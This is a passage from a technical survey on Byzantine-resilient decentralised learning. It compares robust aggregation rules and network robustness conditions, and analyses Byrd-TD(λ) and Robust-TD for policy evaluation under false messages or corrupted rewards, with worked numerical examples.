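Missing links make the problem worse still. He and colleagues describe two fully linked groups of equal size, joined by a single link, with one Byzantine agent linked to both. Everyone in group A holds the number 0. In the first case, everyone in group B also holds 0, and the Byzantine agent pretends to A that it is connected to a third group in which everyone holds 1. In the second case, everyone in group B holds 1 and the invented group holds 0. Group A sees one neighbouring group with 0 and one with 1 in both cases,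 and cannot tell which is real. The true average is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so group A must be wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. The Byzantine agent needs only two links, however large the groups are.

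## Combining neighbours' messages and checking the network

Some error is unavoidable when honest agents differ, but poor design can make it much larger. Its size depends on the aggregation rule each agent uses to combine the messages it receives, and on the network, which determines which agents it receives messages from. Most of these rules come from supervised learning, where a message is a model or a gradient, but they work on any list of numbers, including a critic's parameters.

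### Rules that look for the middle

Suppose an agent holds the value 2.1 and has four neighbours. Three are honest and send 2.0, 2.3 and 2.4. The fourth is Byzantine and sends 50. The four honest values average 2.2, but the mean of all five is 11.76.

For the trimmed mean, the agent takes each coordinate $d$ of its neighbours' messages, drops the F largest and F smallest values, and averages the rest with its own:

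$$[x_i^{+}]_d = \frac{1}{|N_i| - 2F + 1}\Big([x_i]_d + \sum_{j \in K_i(d)} [x_j]_d\Big).$$

Here $|N_i|$ is the number of neighbours, $K_i(d)$ is the set of neighbours left after trimming, and F is the maximum number of Byzantine agents in one neighbourhood. With F = 1, the agent drops 2.0 and 50 and gets 2.27. If the liar sends a very low number instead, the agent drops that number and 2.4 and gets 2.13. Whatever the liar sends, the result stays between these two values, at most 0.07 from the honest average, whereas the plain mean was off by 9.56 when the liar sent 50.

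Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, explain why a false value that survives trimming does little harm. It must fall between two honest values that the agent dropped, so it is a weighted average of them. If the liar sends 2.2, for example, the agent drops 2.0 and 2.4, and 2.2 is halfway between them. The trimmed mean is therefore always a weighted average of honest values, although the liar can influence the weights. Some bias remains because an agent that drops 2F messages always drops at least F honest ones.

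The median takes the middle value in each coordinate and needs no estimate of F. In the example it gives 2.3, and a liar can move it anywhere between 2.1 and 2.3. This range is wider than the trimmed mean's because the median uses less of the honest agents' information.

Both rules treat every coordinate separately, so they can produce a combination unlike anything an agent sent. Take the messages (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The numbers in each add up to 1, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median avoids this by looking for the point with the smallest total distance to all messages,

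$$\arg\min_x \sum_j \lVert x - x_j\rVert,$$

which here is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With a single coordinate it is the same as the ordinary median. It has no closed formula, so each agent has to approximate it in several passes.

A designer might want a guarantee that the result lies among the honest messages in every direction at once. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, point out that repeated local averaging cannot give this guarantee with fewer than $(d+2)F+1$ agents, where $d$ is now the number of parameters. For a critic with 40 parameters and one Byzantine agent, that means at least 43 agents. Most rules used for learning therefore aim only to bring the agents closer to the honest average.

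Krum picks one of the messages instead of averaging them. For each of the $n$ candidates, the agent adds up the squared distances to the $n-F-2$ nearest others, then keeps the candidate with the smallest sum. In the example it counts the two nearest others, and 2.1 and 2.3 tie with a sum of 0.05, so a change in the last decimal place of any nearby value decides between them. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes this discontinuity as an obstacle to running Krum without a coordinator, because agents with almost identical data can pick clearly different messages. The paper proposes that the agents arrive at the same set of signed messages and process them with exact integer arithmetic, which makes their results identical but not necessarily accurate. A liar can also exploit Krum by copying another message. If it sends 2.0, two messages coincide there and Krum selects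 that extreme value.

### Rules that start from the receiver's own value

An agent without a server has one message it can trust, its own. ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, limits how far each neighbour can pull the agent away from it:

$$x_i^{+} = x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathrm{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(z,\tau) = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z\rVert}\Big) z.$$

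Differences shorter than the radius $\tau_i$ count in full, and the agent shortens longer ones to $\tau_i$. In the example, let every weight be 1/5. If the agent could identify the liar, it would give the liar's fifth to itself and move to 2.18. Their analysis sets the radius by

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight of the agent's Byzantine neighbours. This gives a radius of 0.37, so the liar can shift the result by at most 0.075 either way, and a lie of 50 leads to 2.25.

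An agent could compute this radius only if it knew which agents were honest, and then it could ignore the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) adds that the method is very sensitive to the radius and that the effect of clipping too little is unclear. Gaucher and colleagues show that their guarantee requires the radius to adapt to the messages, so a fixed radius does not solve the problem either.

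Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule, CS+, for choosing a radius that an agent can compute. Let $b$ be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest agent. CS+ chooses the largest radius such that the neighbours at least that far away have a total weight of at least $2b$. With one Byzantine neighbour and equal weights, the radius is the second-largest difference, which is 0.3 in the example, and the agent moves to 2.24.

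They also prove a limit on what any rule of this kind can tolerate. It depends on the algebraic connectivity $\mu$ of the honest agents' network, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. The connectivity is zero if the network is disconnected, and it grows as the network becomes harder to cut in two. If $2b \ge \mu$, no algorithm can guarantee on every such network that communication brings the honest agents closer to their average. CS+ gives this guarantee if $4b < \mu$, and ClippedGossip with its ideal radius does so if $8b < \mu$. When every agent has a link of equal weight to every other, $2b < \mu$, $4b < \mu$ and $8b < \mu$ correspond to faulty fractions below one-third, one-fifth and one-ninth. Nobody yet knows whether a practical rule can reach one-third.

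Repeating the consensus step brings the honest agents closer to each other, but each round can add bias by shifting their average. In a fully connected network of 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, the bound for CS+ on the squared shift of the honest average is 0.44 times the initial variance of the honest values after one round and 5.8 times after many rounds. The real shift may be smaller than these upper bounds, but extra rounds can still leave the agents in close agreement on a worse answer.

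*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) introduced the iterative outlier scissor (IOS), which removes messages one at a time. The agent computes the weighted average of all the messages it still trusts and discards the one farthest from that average, but never its own. It does this once for each Byzantine neighbour it expects to have, then averages what remains. In the example, it discards 50 and gets exactly 2.2. A Byzantine neighbour does more damage by sending 2.5. The average of all five messages is then 2.26, which is farther from the honest 2.0 than from 2.5, so the agent discards 2.0 and ends up at 2.325.

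*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) has each agent measure how far its neighbours' messages are from its own value. The agent removes the farthest neighbours until their total weight reaches $\delta_{\max}$, the assumed limit on Byzantine weight, and adds that weight to its own. It then clips the remaining messages with He and colleagues' formula, using the remaining neighbours in place of the unknown honest ones. In the example this gives 2.18. Clipping has no effect here because, with equal weights and a single Byzantine neighbour, the radius is always at least as large as the largest remaining difference.

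Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a low $\delta_{\max}$ and raising it until training reaches the desired accuracy. This could work in the shared-task setting, where agents can test the policy themselves, but with private rewards the designer must set $\delta_{\max}$ in advance.

The next table shows the result of each rule for the agent that holds 2.1. The last column gives the range of results over everything the liar might send in one round.

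| Rule | Result if the liar sends 50 | Range over all lies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 11.76 | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, F = 1 | 2.27 | 2.13 to 2.27 |
| Median, geometric median | 2.30 | 2.10 to 2.30 |
| Krum | 2.10 or 2.30 | 2.00 to 2.40 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal radius | 2.25 | 2.11 to 2.25 |
| CS+ | 2.24 | 2.12 to 2.24 |
| IOS | 2.20 | 2.07 to 2.33 |
| Remove-then-clip | 2.18 | 2.06 to 2.18 |

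IOS handles absurd values perfectly but has one of the widest ranges against carefully chosen false ones, so a designer who tested these rules only with absurd values would rank them wrongly.

The rules also differ in how much computation they take and what information they require. In the next table, $N$ is the number of neighbours and $d$ the number of parameters.

| Rule | What the agent must know | Computing cost per step | Main weakness |
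|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | F | about $dN\log N$, for sorting | Drops at least F honest values per coordinate |
| Median | nothing | about $dN$ | Agents may never agree |
| Geometric median | nothing | about $dN$ per pass | Agents may never agree |
| Krum | F, with at least $2F+3$ messages | about $dN^2$ | Keeps one message and can jump between candidates |
| ClippedGossip | who is honest, for the proven radius | about $dN$ | No proof for a radius that agents can compute |
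| CS+ | $b$ | about $dN$ | Proven only up to half the theoretical limit |
| IOS | number of Byzantine neighbours | about $dN$ per removal | A careful lie can displace an honest value |
| Remove-then-clip | $\delta_{\max}$ | about $dN$ | Also removes honest neighbours with unusual values |

### How separate filtering shifts the average

Even a good rule can move the honest agents' average, because each agent filters its messages separately. The weights of a consensus step form a matrix with one row for each receiver and one column for each sender. Each row adds up to one because each agent takes an average. If each column also adds up to one, the matrix is doubly stochastic, so all agents have the same total influence and their average stays the same from round to round.

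Plain averaging can move honest agents away from their true average. Suppose three agents are in a line, the two at the ends can talk only to the one in the middle, and each averages its own value with those it receives. If they start at 0, 7 and 0, one round takes them to 3.5, 2.33 and 3.5. Their average rises from 2.33 to 3.11, and all three eventually settle at 3. The weights given to the middle agent's value add up to 4/3 instead of 1, so it counts for too much. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects this by giving each link the weight $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the larger number of neighbours at its two ends. Each agent gives the remaining weight to its own value. From the same start, these weights bring all three agents to the true average in a single round.

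Trimming breaks such a balance even when every agent is linked to every other. Suppose the example's four honest agents all apply the trimmed mean while the liar sends 50 to each. The agents with 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 all drop 2.0, while the agent with 2.0 averages its own value with 2.3 and 2.4. The columns for 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 then add up to 1/3, 1, 4/3 and 4/3, so 2.0 has a weight of one twelfth in the first round's average instead of a quarter. The honest average moves from 2.2 to 2.26 in that round, and after more rounds all four agents settle at 2.27.

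Wu, Chen and Ling separate this effect from the direct damage of the lies. They compare each agent's result with a weighted average of the honest messages it received, and call the matrix of those weights the virtual mixing matrix. Its imbalance is $\chi^2$, the mean squared difference between its column sums and one. A contraction constant $\rho$ measures the direct damage. An agent's result may differ from its honest weighted average by at most $\rho$ times the largest distance between that average and an honest message it uses. If $\rho$ is small enough for the agents to stay close together, the squared length of the gradient that remains after long training is of order

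$$(\rho^2 h + \chi^2)\,(\sigma^2 + \zeta^2),$$

where $h$ is the number of honest agents, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in their gradients and $\zeta^2$ their heterogeneity.

The imbalance would matter even if agents removed every false message. With $\rho = 0$ and steadily shrinking step sizes, the team in their example optimises an unequally weighted average of its members' objectives. In the private-reward setting, some agents' rewards therefore count for more than others' just because of their position in the network.

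IOS is designed to avoid the imbalance. Agents start with doubly stochastic weights, and the virtual matrix adds each Byzantine neighbour's weight to the receiver's own. This matrix stays doubly stochastic as long as the largest weights an agent could discard add up to less than one-third. To choose the initial weights, agents need to know how many neighbours each of their neighbours has, but a Byzantine agent can misreport this. Wu, Chen and Ling therefore suggest first running a separate algorithm that maps the network despite false reports.

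Their proof that IOS agents stay close to agreement needs a much stricter limit. With the constants in their theorem, a fully linked network must have more than 9,000 honest agents before the guarantee covers even one Byzantine agent. In their simulations, though, 20 honest agents coped well with up to six Byzantine ones.

### What comparisons of the rules found

In one experiment, Wu, Chen and Ling trained a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits. Ten honest agents each had images of only one digit, so an agent that learned alone recognised 10 per cent of the test images. Two Byzantine agents joined them in a network of two tightly linked groups.

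The Byzantine agents tried several attacks. In the sign-flipping attack, they send the negative of the honest average. In the isolation attack, they choose messages that would make a plain average equal the receiver's own value, which cuts the receiver off from its neighbours. In the "a little is enough" attack, they use small errors that blend in with the honest messages. The percentages below are average accuracies on test images.

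| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | A little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 77.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 77.6 | 74.6 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| Geometric median | 89.3 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 88.6 |
| Krum | 17.5 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 82.6 |
| Clipping around own value, fixed radius | 91.7 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 91.1 |
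| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 |

Krum and the median did badly even without an attack, because they discarded most of what agents with other digits sent. When all agents had similar data, nearly every rule reached about 91 per cent under most attacks. The main difficulty is therefore differences between agents' data, which matters for private rewards, where agents differ by design.

IOS is the best overall, and Wu, Chen and Ling conclude that it works well in all their experiments. But in the last column it is about eight points behind plain averaging. The small lies did almost no damage by themselves, and IOS lost more by discarding honest messages than it gained by filtering. They used a second network to measure the effect of an unbalanced matrix. Under sign-flipping on that network, IOS reached about 90.2 per cent, compared with 89.3 for a similar rule without doubly stochastic weights.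 The loss of symmetry reduced accuracy, but the choice of rule mattered much more.

He and colleagues compared their rule, ClippedGossip, with the trimmed mean and the median on the simpler task of agreeing on an average, in networks of varying connectivity. The trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when Byzantine agents had little weight and the network was well connected. ClippedGossip's error grew almost in proportion to $\delta_{\max}/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the connectivity of the honest agents, from 0 to 1. Trimming nevertheless remains common in reinforcement learning. It is simple to analyse one coordinate at a time, and it keeps each parameter within the range of honest values.

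Newer work mostly refines these ideas. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) analyses trimming, IOS and self-centred clipping using the same two quantities, $\rho$ and the virtual mixing matrix. Another approach mixes similar messages before aggregating them, so that honest messages differ less. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) warns that this preparation takes extra computing and can lower the fraction of faulty participants a rule can tolerate. Server-based methods now borrow from decentralised ones too. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), a server prepares its messages by simulating one round of a decentralised robust rule.

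Two other proposals are meant to reduce what agents must know beforehand. *DeFSM* (2026) uses a variant of the geometric median whose tolerance adapts to the data, so nobody has to estimate the number of Byzantine participants. In *FedSharp* (2026), an agent first screens the models it receives, then averages the ones with the lowest loss on its own data. He et al. objected that an earlier filter of this type works only if all agents have similar data. Such a filter therefore suits a shared task better than a setting with private rewards, where a critic that fits the team's average reward may fit an agent's own reward badly.

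### Why many neighbours are not enough

Even the best rule cannot help an agent that discards every message from another part of the network. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example with ten agents, all honest, in two groups of five. Each agent is linked to every other agent in its group and to exactly one in the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10, and all agents use the trimmed mean with F = 1.

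An agent in the first group receives 0 four times and 10 once. It drops 10 as the largest value and one of the zeros as the smallest, and stays at 0. Likewise, agents in the second group always drop the 0. The groups never agree, although every agent has five neighbours and splitting the network would require removing five agents. CS+ set to allow for one Byzantine neighbour also gets stuck, since its radius, the second-largest difference, is zero.

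The property that matters is r-robustness, which means that for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. In the example, each agent has only one neighbour outside its group of five, so the network is only 1-robust. An r-robust network stays connected after losing fewer than r agents, but a network can be well connected without being r-robust.

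LeBlanc and colleagues proved in 2013 that agents reach agreement by trimming if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and each honest agent has at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours. Among the honest agents with the highest values or among those with the lowest, some agent has at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside its group. If it is in the group with the highest values, at most $F$ of these outside neighbours are Byzantine, so at least $F+1$ are honest and have lower values. The agent drops only the $F$ smallest values it receives, so it keeps at least one value below its group's, which lowers its own value. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values therefore keeps shrinking.

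The agents end up at some value between the lowest and highest honest starting values, not necessarily at the average. The theorem covers only the consensus step, not the learning steps in between. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, although *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that it cannot be weakened in general, because for every $F$ some $2F$-robust network fails. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that when at most $F$ agents in the whole network misbehave and each sends the same false value to all its neighbours, agreement is certain if and only if the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. This means that in any two disjoint groups, either all members of one group have at least $F+1$ neighbours outside their own group, or at least $F+1$ agents across the two groups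 have that many.

A network of $n$ agents can be at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, because when it is split into two halves, no agent has more than $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ neighbours in the other half. A $(2F+1)$-robust network therefore needs at least $4F+1$ agents. Sparse networks are much less robust. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that networks in which every agent has three neighbours offer no useful robustness. It tested such a network with two malicious agents and found that trimming did worse than a rule that makes each agent always keep some weight on its starting value. However, agents following that rule do not reach full agreement.

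### Checking a network, or avoiding the check

Checking r-robustness directly means examining every pair of disjoint groups of agents. Ten agents have about 28,500 such pairs, and thirty have about $10^{14}$. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram proved that the problem is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. A single bad pair quickly proves that a network fails, but probably no method can quickly confirm robustness for every large network. For this reason, Lee and Panagou object to the resilient actor-critic methods that depend on (2F+1)-robustness. Their own condition for attacks on links, (r, r′)-redundancy, takes only polynomial time to check.

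Most designers avoid the problem by building networks whose robustness they already know. In a circulant network, agents sit on a ring and each has links to others at the same fixed distances. This regular structure makes the network's robustness easier to calculate. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) finds networks that reach the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links. An r-robust network also stays r-robust when a new agent joins with links to r existing agents.

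Random links work surprisingly well too. If each pair of agents has a link with probability $p$, Zhang, Fata and Sundaram show that r-robustness appears at the same threshold as ordinary r-connectivity,

$$p = \frac{\ln n + (r-1)\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

For 1,000 agents and r = 3, this is about 11 links per agent. The result holds as $n$ grows without limit, so a designer should allow some margin in a real network. The two-group network is thus unusual among random networks, but robots that gather in two rooms could easily form a similar one.

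Mobile robots can influence their communication links by choosing where they stand. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) proposes a family of robot networks that are robust enough without having to be checked. In *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022), links can fail at random, and the robots pick the positions most likely to give a robust network. Where positions are fixed, agents can relay messages over several links. Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that trimming then needs fewer direct connections, though the agents send more messages.

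Counting each agent's neighbours is sometimes enough to show that a network is robust. The smaller of two disjoint groups has at most $n/2$ members, so a network of even size is r-robust if every agent has at least $n/2 + r - 1$ neighbours. The two groups of five become 3-robust, as F = 1 requires, once each agent has three links to the other group instead of one, giving it seven neighbours in total.

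Designers who use CS+ can instead check the algebraic connectivity, which a computer finds quickly even for large networks. The theorem refers to the honest agents' network, and nobody knows in advance which agents are honest. But when all links have weight one, removing an agent lowers the algebraic connectivity by at most one, so a value above 5F for the whole network meets the condition for CS+ wherever the F Byzantine agents are. For the two groups of five, the value is 2 with one cross-link per agent, which is too low for F = 1. Giving each agent three cross-links while keeping both groups fully linked raises it to 6, which is enough.

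## Evaluating a fixed policy with trimmed averages

The actor relies on the critic's evaluations to improve its policy, so agents must be able to evaluate a policy safely before they can learn one safely. Evaluation is also the easiest part of the actor-critic loop to analyse. While the policy stays fixed, the probabilities of rewards and state transitions do not change, and with a linear value function the agents are solving a single system of linear equations. Sun, Wang and colleagues studied the case where rewards are private and every agent is honest in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In 2020, Wu and colleagues added Byzantine agents and proposed Byrd-TD(λ), which uses the trimmed mean as its consensus step. They published the journal version, *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Policy Evaluation With Linear Function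 Approximation*, in 2021.

### One round of Byrd-TD(λ)

Byrd-TD(λ) works in the private-reward setting. Links may be one-way, so an agent may receive messages from a neighbour it cannot send to. Each honest agent $i$ keeps a parameter vector $v^i$ and estimates the value of state $s$ as $\varphi(s)^\top v^i$. Each time step runs as follows.

1. The agent sees the state move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receives its private reward $r^i_{t+1}$.
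2. It updates its eligibility trace, a fading record of the features of recent states: $z_t = \gamma\lambda z_{t-1} + \varphi(s_t)$. Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the record fades.
3. It computes the TD error $\delta^i_t$ from its own reward and parameters. Multiplied by the trace, this gives the local increment $\delta^i_t z_t$.
4. It sends its parameters to its neighbours and receives theirs.
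5. It combines them with its own parameters by the trimmed mean, one coordinate at a time. Call the result $\bar v^i_t$.
6. It adds the local increment, scaled by the step size: $v^i_{t+1} = \bar v^i_t + \eta_t\,\delta^i_t z_t$.

With $\lambda = 0$, the trace contains only the present state's features, and the algorithm makes the plain TD correction. With a larger $\lambda$, each correction also adjusts the estimates for earlier states. This can improve the final estimate, because a linear formula can rarely match the true value function exactly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that the error of the estimate TD learning converges to is at most $(1-\gamma\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest error any linear formula could achieve. For $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor is 10 at $\lambda = 0$ and 5.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$.

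This example of a single update uses two features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.5$, a step size of 0.1 and F = 1. The agent's weights are (2, 1). The previous state had features (1, 0), and the trace so far is also (1, 0). The current state has features (0, 1), and the next state has features (1, 0). The new trace is $0.45 \times (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.45, 1)$. With a reward of 0.7, the TD error is $0.7 + 0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 1.5$, and the scaled increment is $0.1 \times 1.5 \times (0.45, 1) = (0.0675, 0.15)$.

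Three honest neighbours send (2.2, 1.1), (1.9, 0.8) and (2.1, 1.3), and a Byzantine one sends (−30, 1.2). In the first coordinate the agent drops −30 and 2.2, and averages 1.9 and 2.1 with its own 2 to get 2. In the second it drops 0.8 and 1.3, and averages 1.1 and 1.2 with its own 1 to get 1.1. After it adds the increment, its new parameters are (2.0675, 1.25). The second average includes the Byzantine neighbour's 1.2, but that value lies between the honest values 1.1 and 1.3. Plain averaging would have put the first coordinate at −4.36 before the increment.

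### Why proofs for gradient descent do not carry over

Before Wu and colleagues wrote their paper, others had analysed trimmed averages in decentralised gradient descent. Those proofs show that each step lowers a loss function, apart from some noise and bias, but TD learning has no such function.

A three-state example shows this. Suppose the state usually moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and occasionally stays where it is. The agent uses plain TD with a separate estimate for each state. Raising its estimate for state 2 changes its corrections for state 1, because state 2 often follows state 1, but raising its estimate for state 1 doesn't change its corrections for state 2. If the expected TD correction were the gradient of a smooth function, these two effects would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The expected correction is therefore not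 the gradient of any smooth function.

What replaces the loss function is the distance to the solution $v^*$. Bhandari, Russo and Singal showed in 2018 that the expected plain TD correction $\bar g(v)$ always points at least partly towards $v^*$:

$$(v^* - v)^\top \bar g(v) \;\ge\; \omega\,(1-\gamma)\,\lVert v^* - v\rVert^2.$$

If each state has its own estimate, $\omega$ is the share of time the team spends in its least visited state. In general, it is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^\top$ over the visited states. The pull towards the solution is weak when some states are rarely visited or when $\gamma$ is close to one, so any persistent bias can move the estimates further from the solution.

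Dependence between samples also makes the analysis harder. Many proofs for gradient descent assume that every step uses fresh, independent data, but a team in one environment learns from one long sequence of states, each of which depends on the one before. A single correction can therefore be biased even if its long-run average is right. To handle this, the analysis has to condition on a state far enough in the past for the dependence to fade, and the time this takes is the mixing time of the chain of states.

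### What the theorems promise

The guarantees for Byrd-TD(λ) require the usual conditions for linear TD learning: the state keeps moving through the whole state space without falling into a fixed cycle, and the features are bounded and none is redundant. The honest agents' rewards can differ from their average by only a limited amount. Some honest agent must also still be able to influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries, whichever honest messages the trimming removes.

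Wu and colleagues show that, with decreasing step sizes, the honest agents reach agreement. They also give a finite-time bound on the agents' distance from the solution for the honest agents' average reward. Part of this bound shrinks during training and part remains, so it guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of that solution. The theorems do not cover constant step sizes.

The reason for agreement is fairly simple. All honest agents see the same states and keep the same trace, so if two of them have equal parameters, their increments differ only by the difference between their rewards. The randomness of the environment does not drive them apart. Suppose their rewards typically differ by $\Delta$ and each consensus step multiplies their disagreement by a factor $q < 1$. Their disagreement then settles at around

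$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta}{1-q}$$

(for features of size 1 and no trace), and it goes to zero as $\eta$ does. If the step size falls as $1/t$, the squared disagreement falls as $1/t^2$.

Agreement on the wrong value is harder to prevent. Since each agent trims separately, part of the disagreement turns into a shift of the honest average in every round. This shift is proportional to the step size, but so is the TD correction that should undo it. The step size cancels, and smaller steps leave the same error behind. What remains is roughly proportional to

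$$\frac{D\,\Delta}{(1-q)\,\omega\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where $D$ is the share of the disagreement that trimming turns into a shift.

This rough calculation shows why the remaining error in the theorems depends on two quantities, the variation of the honest agents' rewards and a number $D_G$ that Wu and colleagues call "network unsaturation". $D_G$ measures how far the team is from the ideal in which every honest agent averages evenly over all honest agents. Missing links and trimming both increase $D_G$. A designer can therefore reduce the error by adding links, whereas the reward variation is set by the task.

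The effect shows up even in a task with a single state. Four honest agents receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 at every step, one Byzantine agent joins them, and everyone has a link to everyone else. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the correct value is 10. The agents use Byrd-TD(0) with F = 1 and a constant step size, and the Byzantine agent always sends either a very low or a very high number. The estimates settle at these values:

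| Byzantine agent sends | Step size | The three agents with reward 0 | The agent with reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| very low numbers | 0.1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| very low numbers | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 |
| very high numbers | 0.1 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| very high numbers | 0.01 | 13.32 | 13.36 |

A step size ten times smaller brings the agents about ten times closer together but does not reduce the error. If the fourth agent's reward were 2 instead of 4, every number in the table, the correct value and the error would all halve.

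No algorithm could guarantee an error smaller than the trimmed mean's error of 10 here, even though the correct value is itself only 10. The Byzantine agent could pass for an honest one with a reward of −4, so the correct value could be either 10 or −10. The trimmed mean's answer of 0 is 10 away from both, and any other answer would be further from one of them.

Hairi and colleagues write that the closest earlier work on this problem, apparently Byrd-TD(λ), implicitly assumes that all agents have the same reward. This is an overstatement, because that work's analysis allows rewards to differ and adds a term for the difference to the remaining error. But the term disappears only when the rewards are identical, so their complaint is a fair warning that the theorem may guarantee little for a team with very different rewards.

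Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on cooperative navigation, the landmark-covering task that Hairi and colleagues later used under the name Simple Spread. They conclude that the experiments confirm the algorithm's robustness. Their error curves can show that trimming withstands an attack that ruins plain averaging, but they are less useful for predicting how much error will remain in another team, since that depends on the rewards and the network. The later comparison by Hairi and colleagues provides some independent support, because their own algorithm, which has nearly the same structure, did best overall.

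### When the rewards themselves are false

Trimming protects an agent against false messages from its neighbours but not against false readings from its own sensors. Suppose every robot in a team receives a false reward once in a hundred steps. They all follow the algorithm but send estimates affected by false data. If they were counted as Byzantine, the number of Byzantine agents would exceed any limit F.

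Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, studied this fault for a single learner. At each step, independently of the past, the learner sees its true reward with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise sees a number the adversary chooses. The adversary knows the whole task, and the false rewards can be any size. The learner always sees the correct states.

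Plain TD fails for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. It averages the rewards it sees, so it converges to a mixture of the correct answer, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, and the answer for the adversary's rewards, with weight $\varepsilon$. The adversary can make up for a small weight by sending extreme rewards. For example, suppose the true reward is always 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an adversary that sends −999 whenever it can brings both the average reward and the estimated value to zero. Maity and Mitra prove that the adversary can lead the learner to any parameters.

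If all true rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, the learner can use a much simpler defence, which is to clip every reward to that range. The adversary can then shift the average by at most 0.001 and the value by at most 0.1. The problem is harder when true rewards are occasionally huge, because a fixed range would cut off genuine ones. Maity and Mitra allow for this case, assuming only that the average reward in each state and the variance around it are bounded.

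Their algorithm, Robust-TD, uses the fact that the TD correction has two parts,

$$\big(\gamma\,\varphi(s_{t+1})^\top v - \varphi(s_t)^\top v\big)\,\varphi(s_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{t+1}\,\varphi(s_t),$$

and that false rewards can enter only the second. Robust-TD leaves the first part alone. In place of the second it uses a robust estimate of its long-run average, which it recomputes at every step from all the rewards so far, one feature at a time.

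The estimate is a median of means. The learner divides its samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose 14 of 15 rewards are close to 1 and the other is a false reward of 1,000. With five groups of three, the averages might be 1.0, 0.9, 334, 1.1 and 1.0. The median is 1.0, and it would be the same if the false reward were a million. A false reward can distort only its own group's average, so the method works as long as most groups contain no false rewards. A plain median of all 15 rewards would also resist the false one, but a median can be far from the mean when rewards are skewed, and the value function depends on the mean.

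Neighbouring samples resemble each other because they come from one sequence of states. The learner therefore keeps only samples that are many mixing times apart and treats these as almost independent. Maity and Mitra describe the rest of the estimator as standard. They say their analysis is new because earlier results on robust averages assumed independent data.

As a last safeguard, the learner replaces the median-of-means estimate with zero for that step if the estimate's length exceeds a threshold. The estimate is accurate with high probability, but in the rare cases where it fails, the adversary's arbitrarily large values could make the average error over all cases very large. The threshold must be low enough to limit this error and high enough to let nearly every accurate estimate pass. To set it, the learner must know $\varepsilon$, the mixing time, and bounds on the average rewards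 and the variance.

After $T$ steps, with a constant step size chosen to suit $T$, the expected squared distance to the solution is at most of order

$$\frac{\tau\,\sigma^2}{T}\,G \;+\; \varepsilon\,\sigma_1^2\,G, \qquad G = \frac{K}{\omega^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

leaving out logarithms in the first term. Here $\tau$ is a mixing time and $K$ the number of features. The number $\sigma_1$ is the largest of 1, the bound on the average rewards and the standard deviation $\rho$ of the reward noise, while $\sigma$ also takes account of the size of the starting point and the solution. The first term is what plain TD achieves without an adversary. The second is the price of corruption, and it does not depend on how large the false rewards are.

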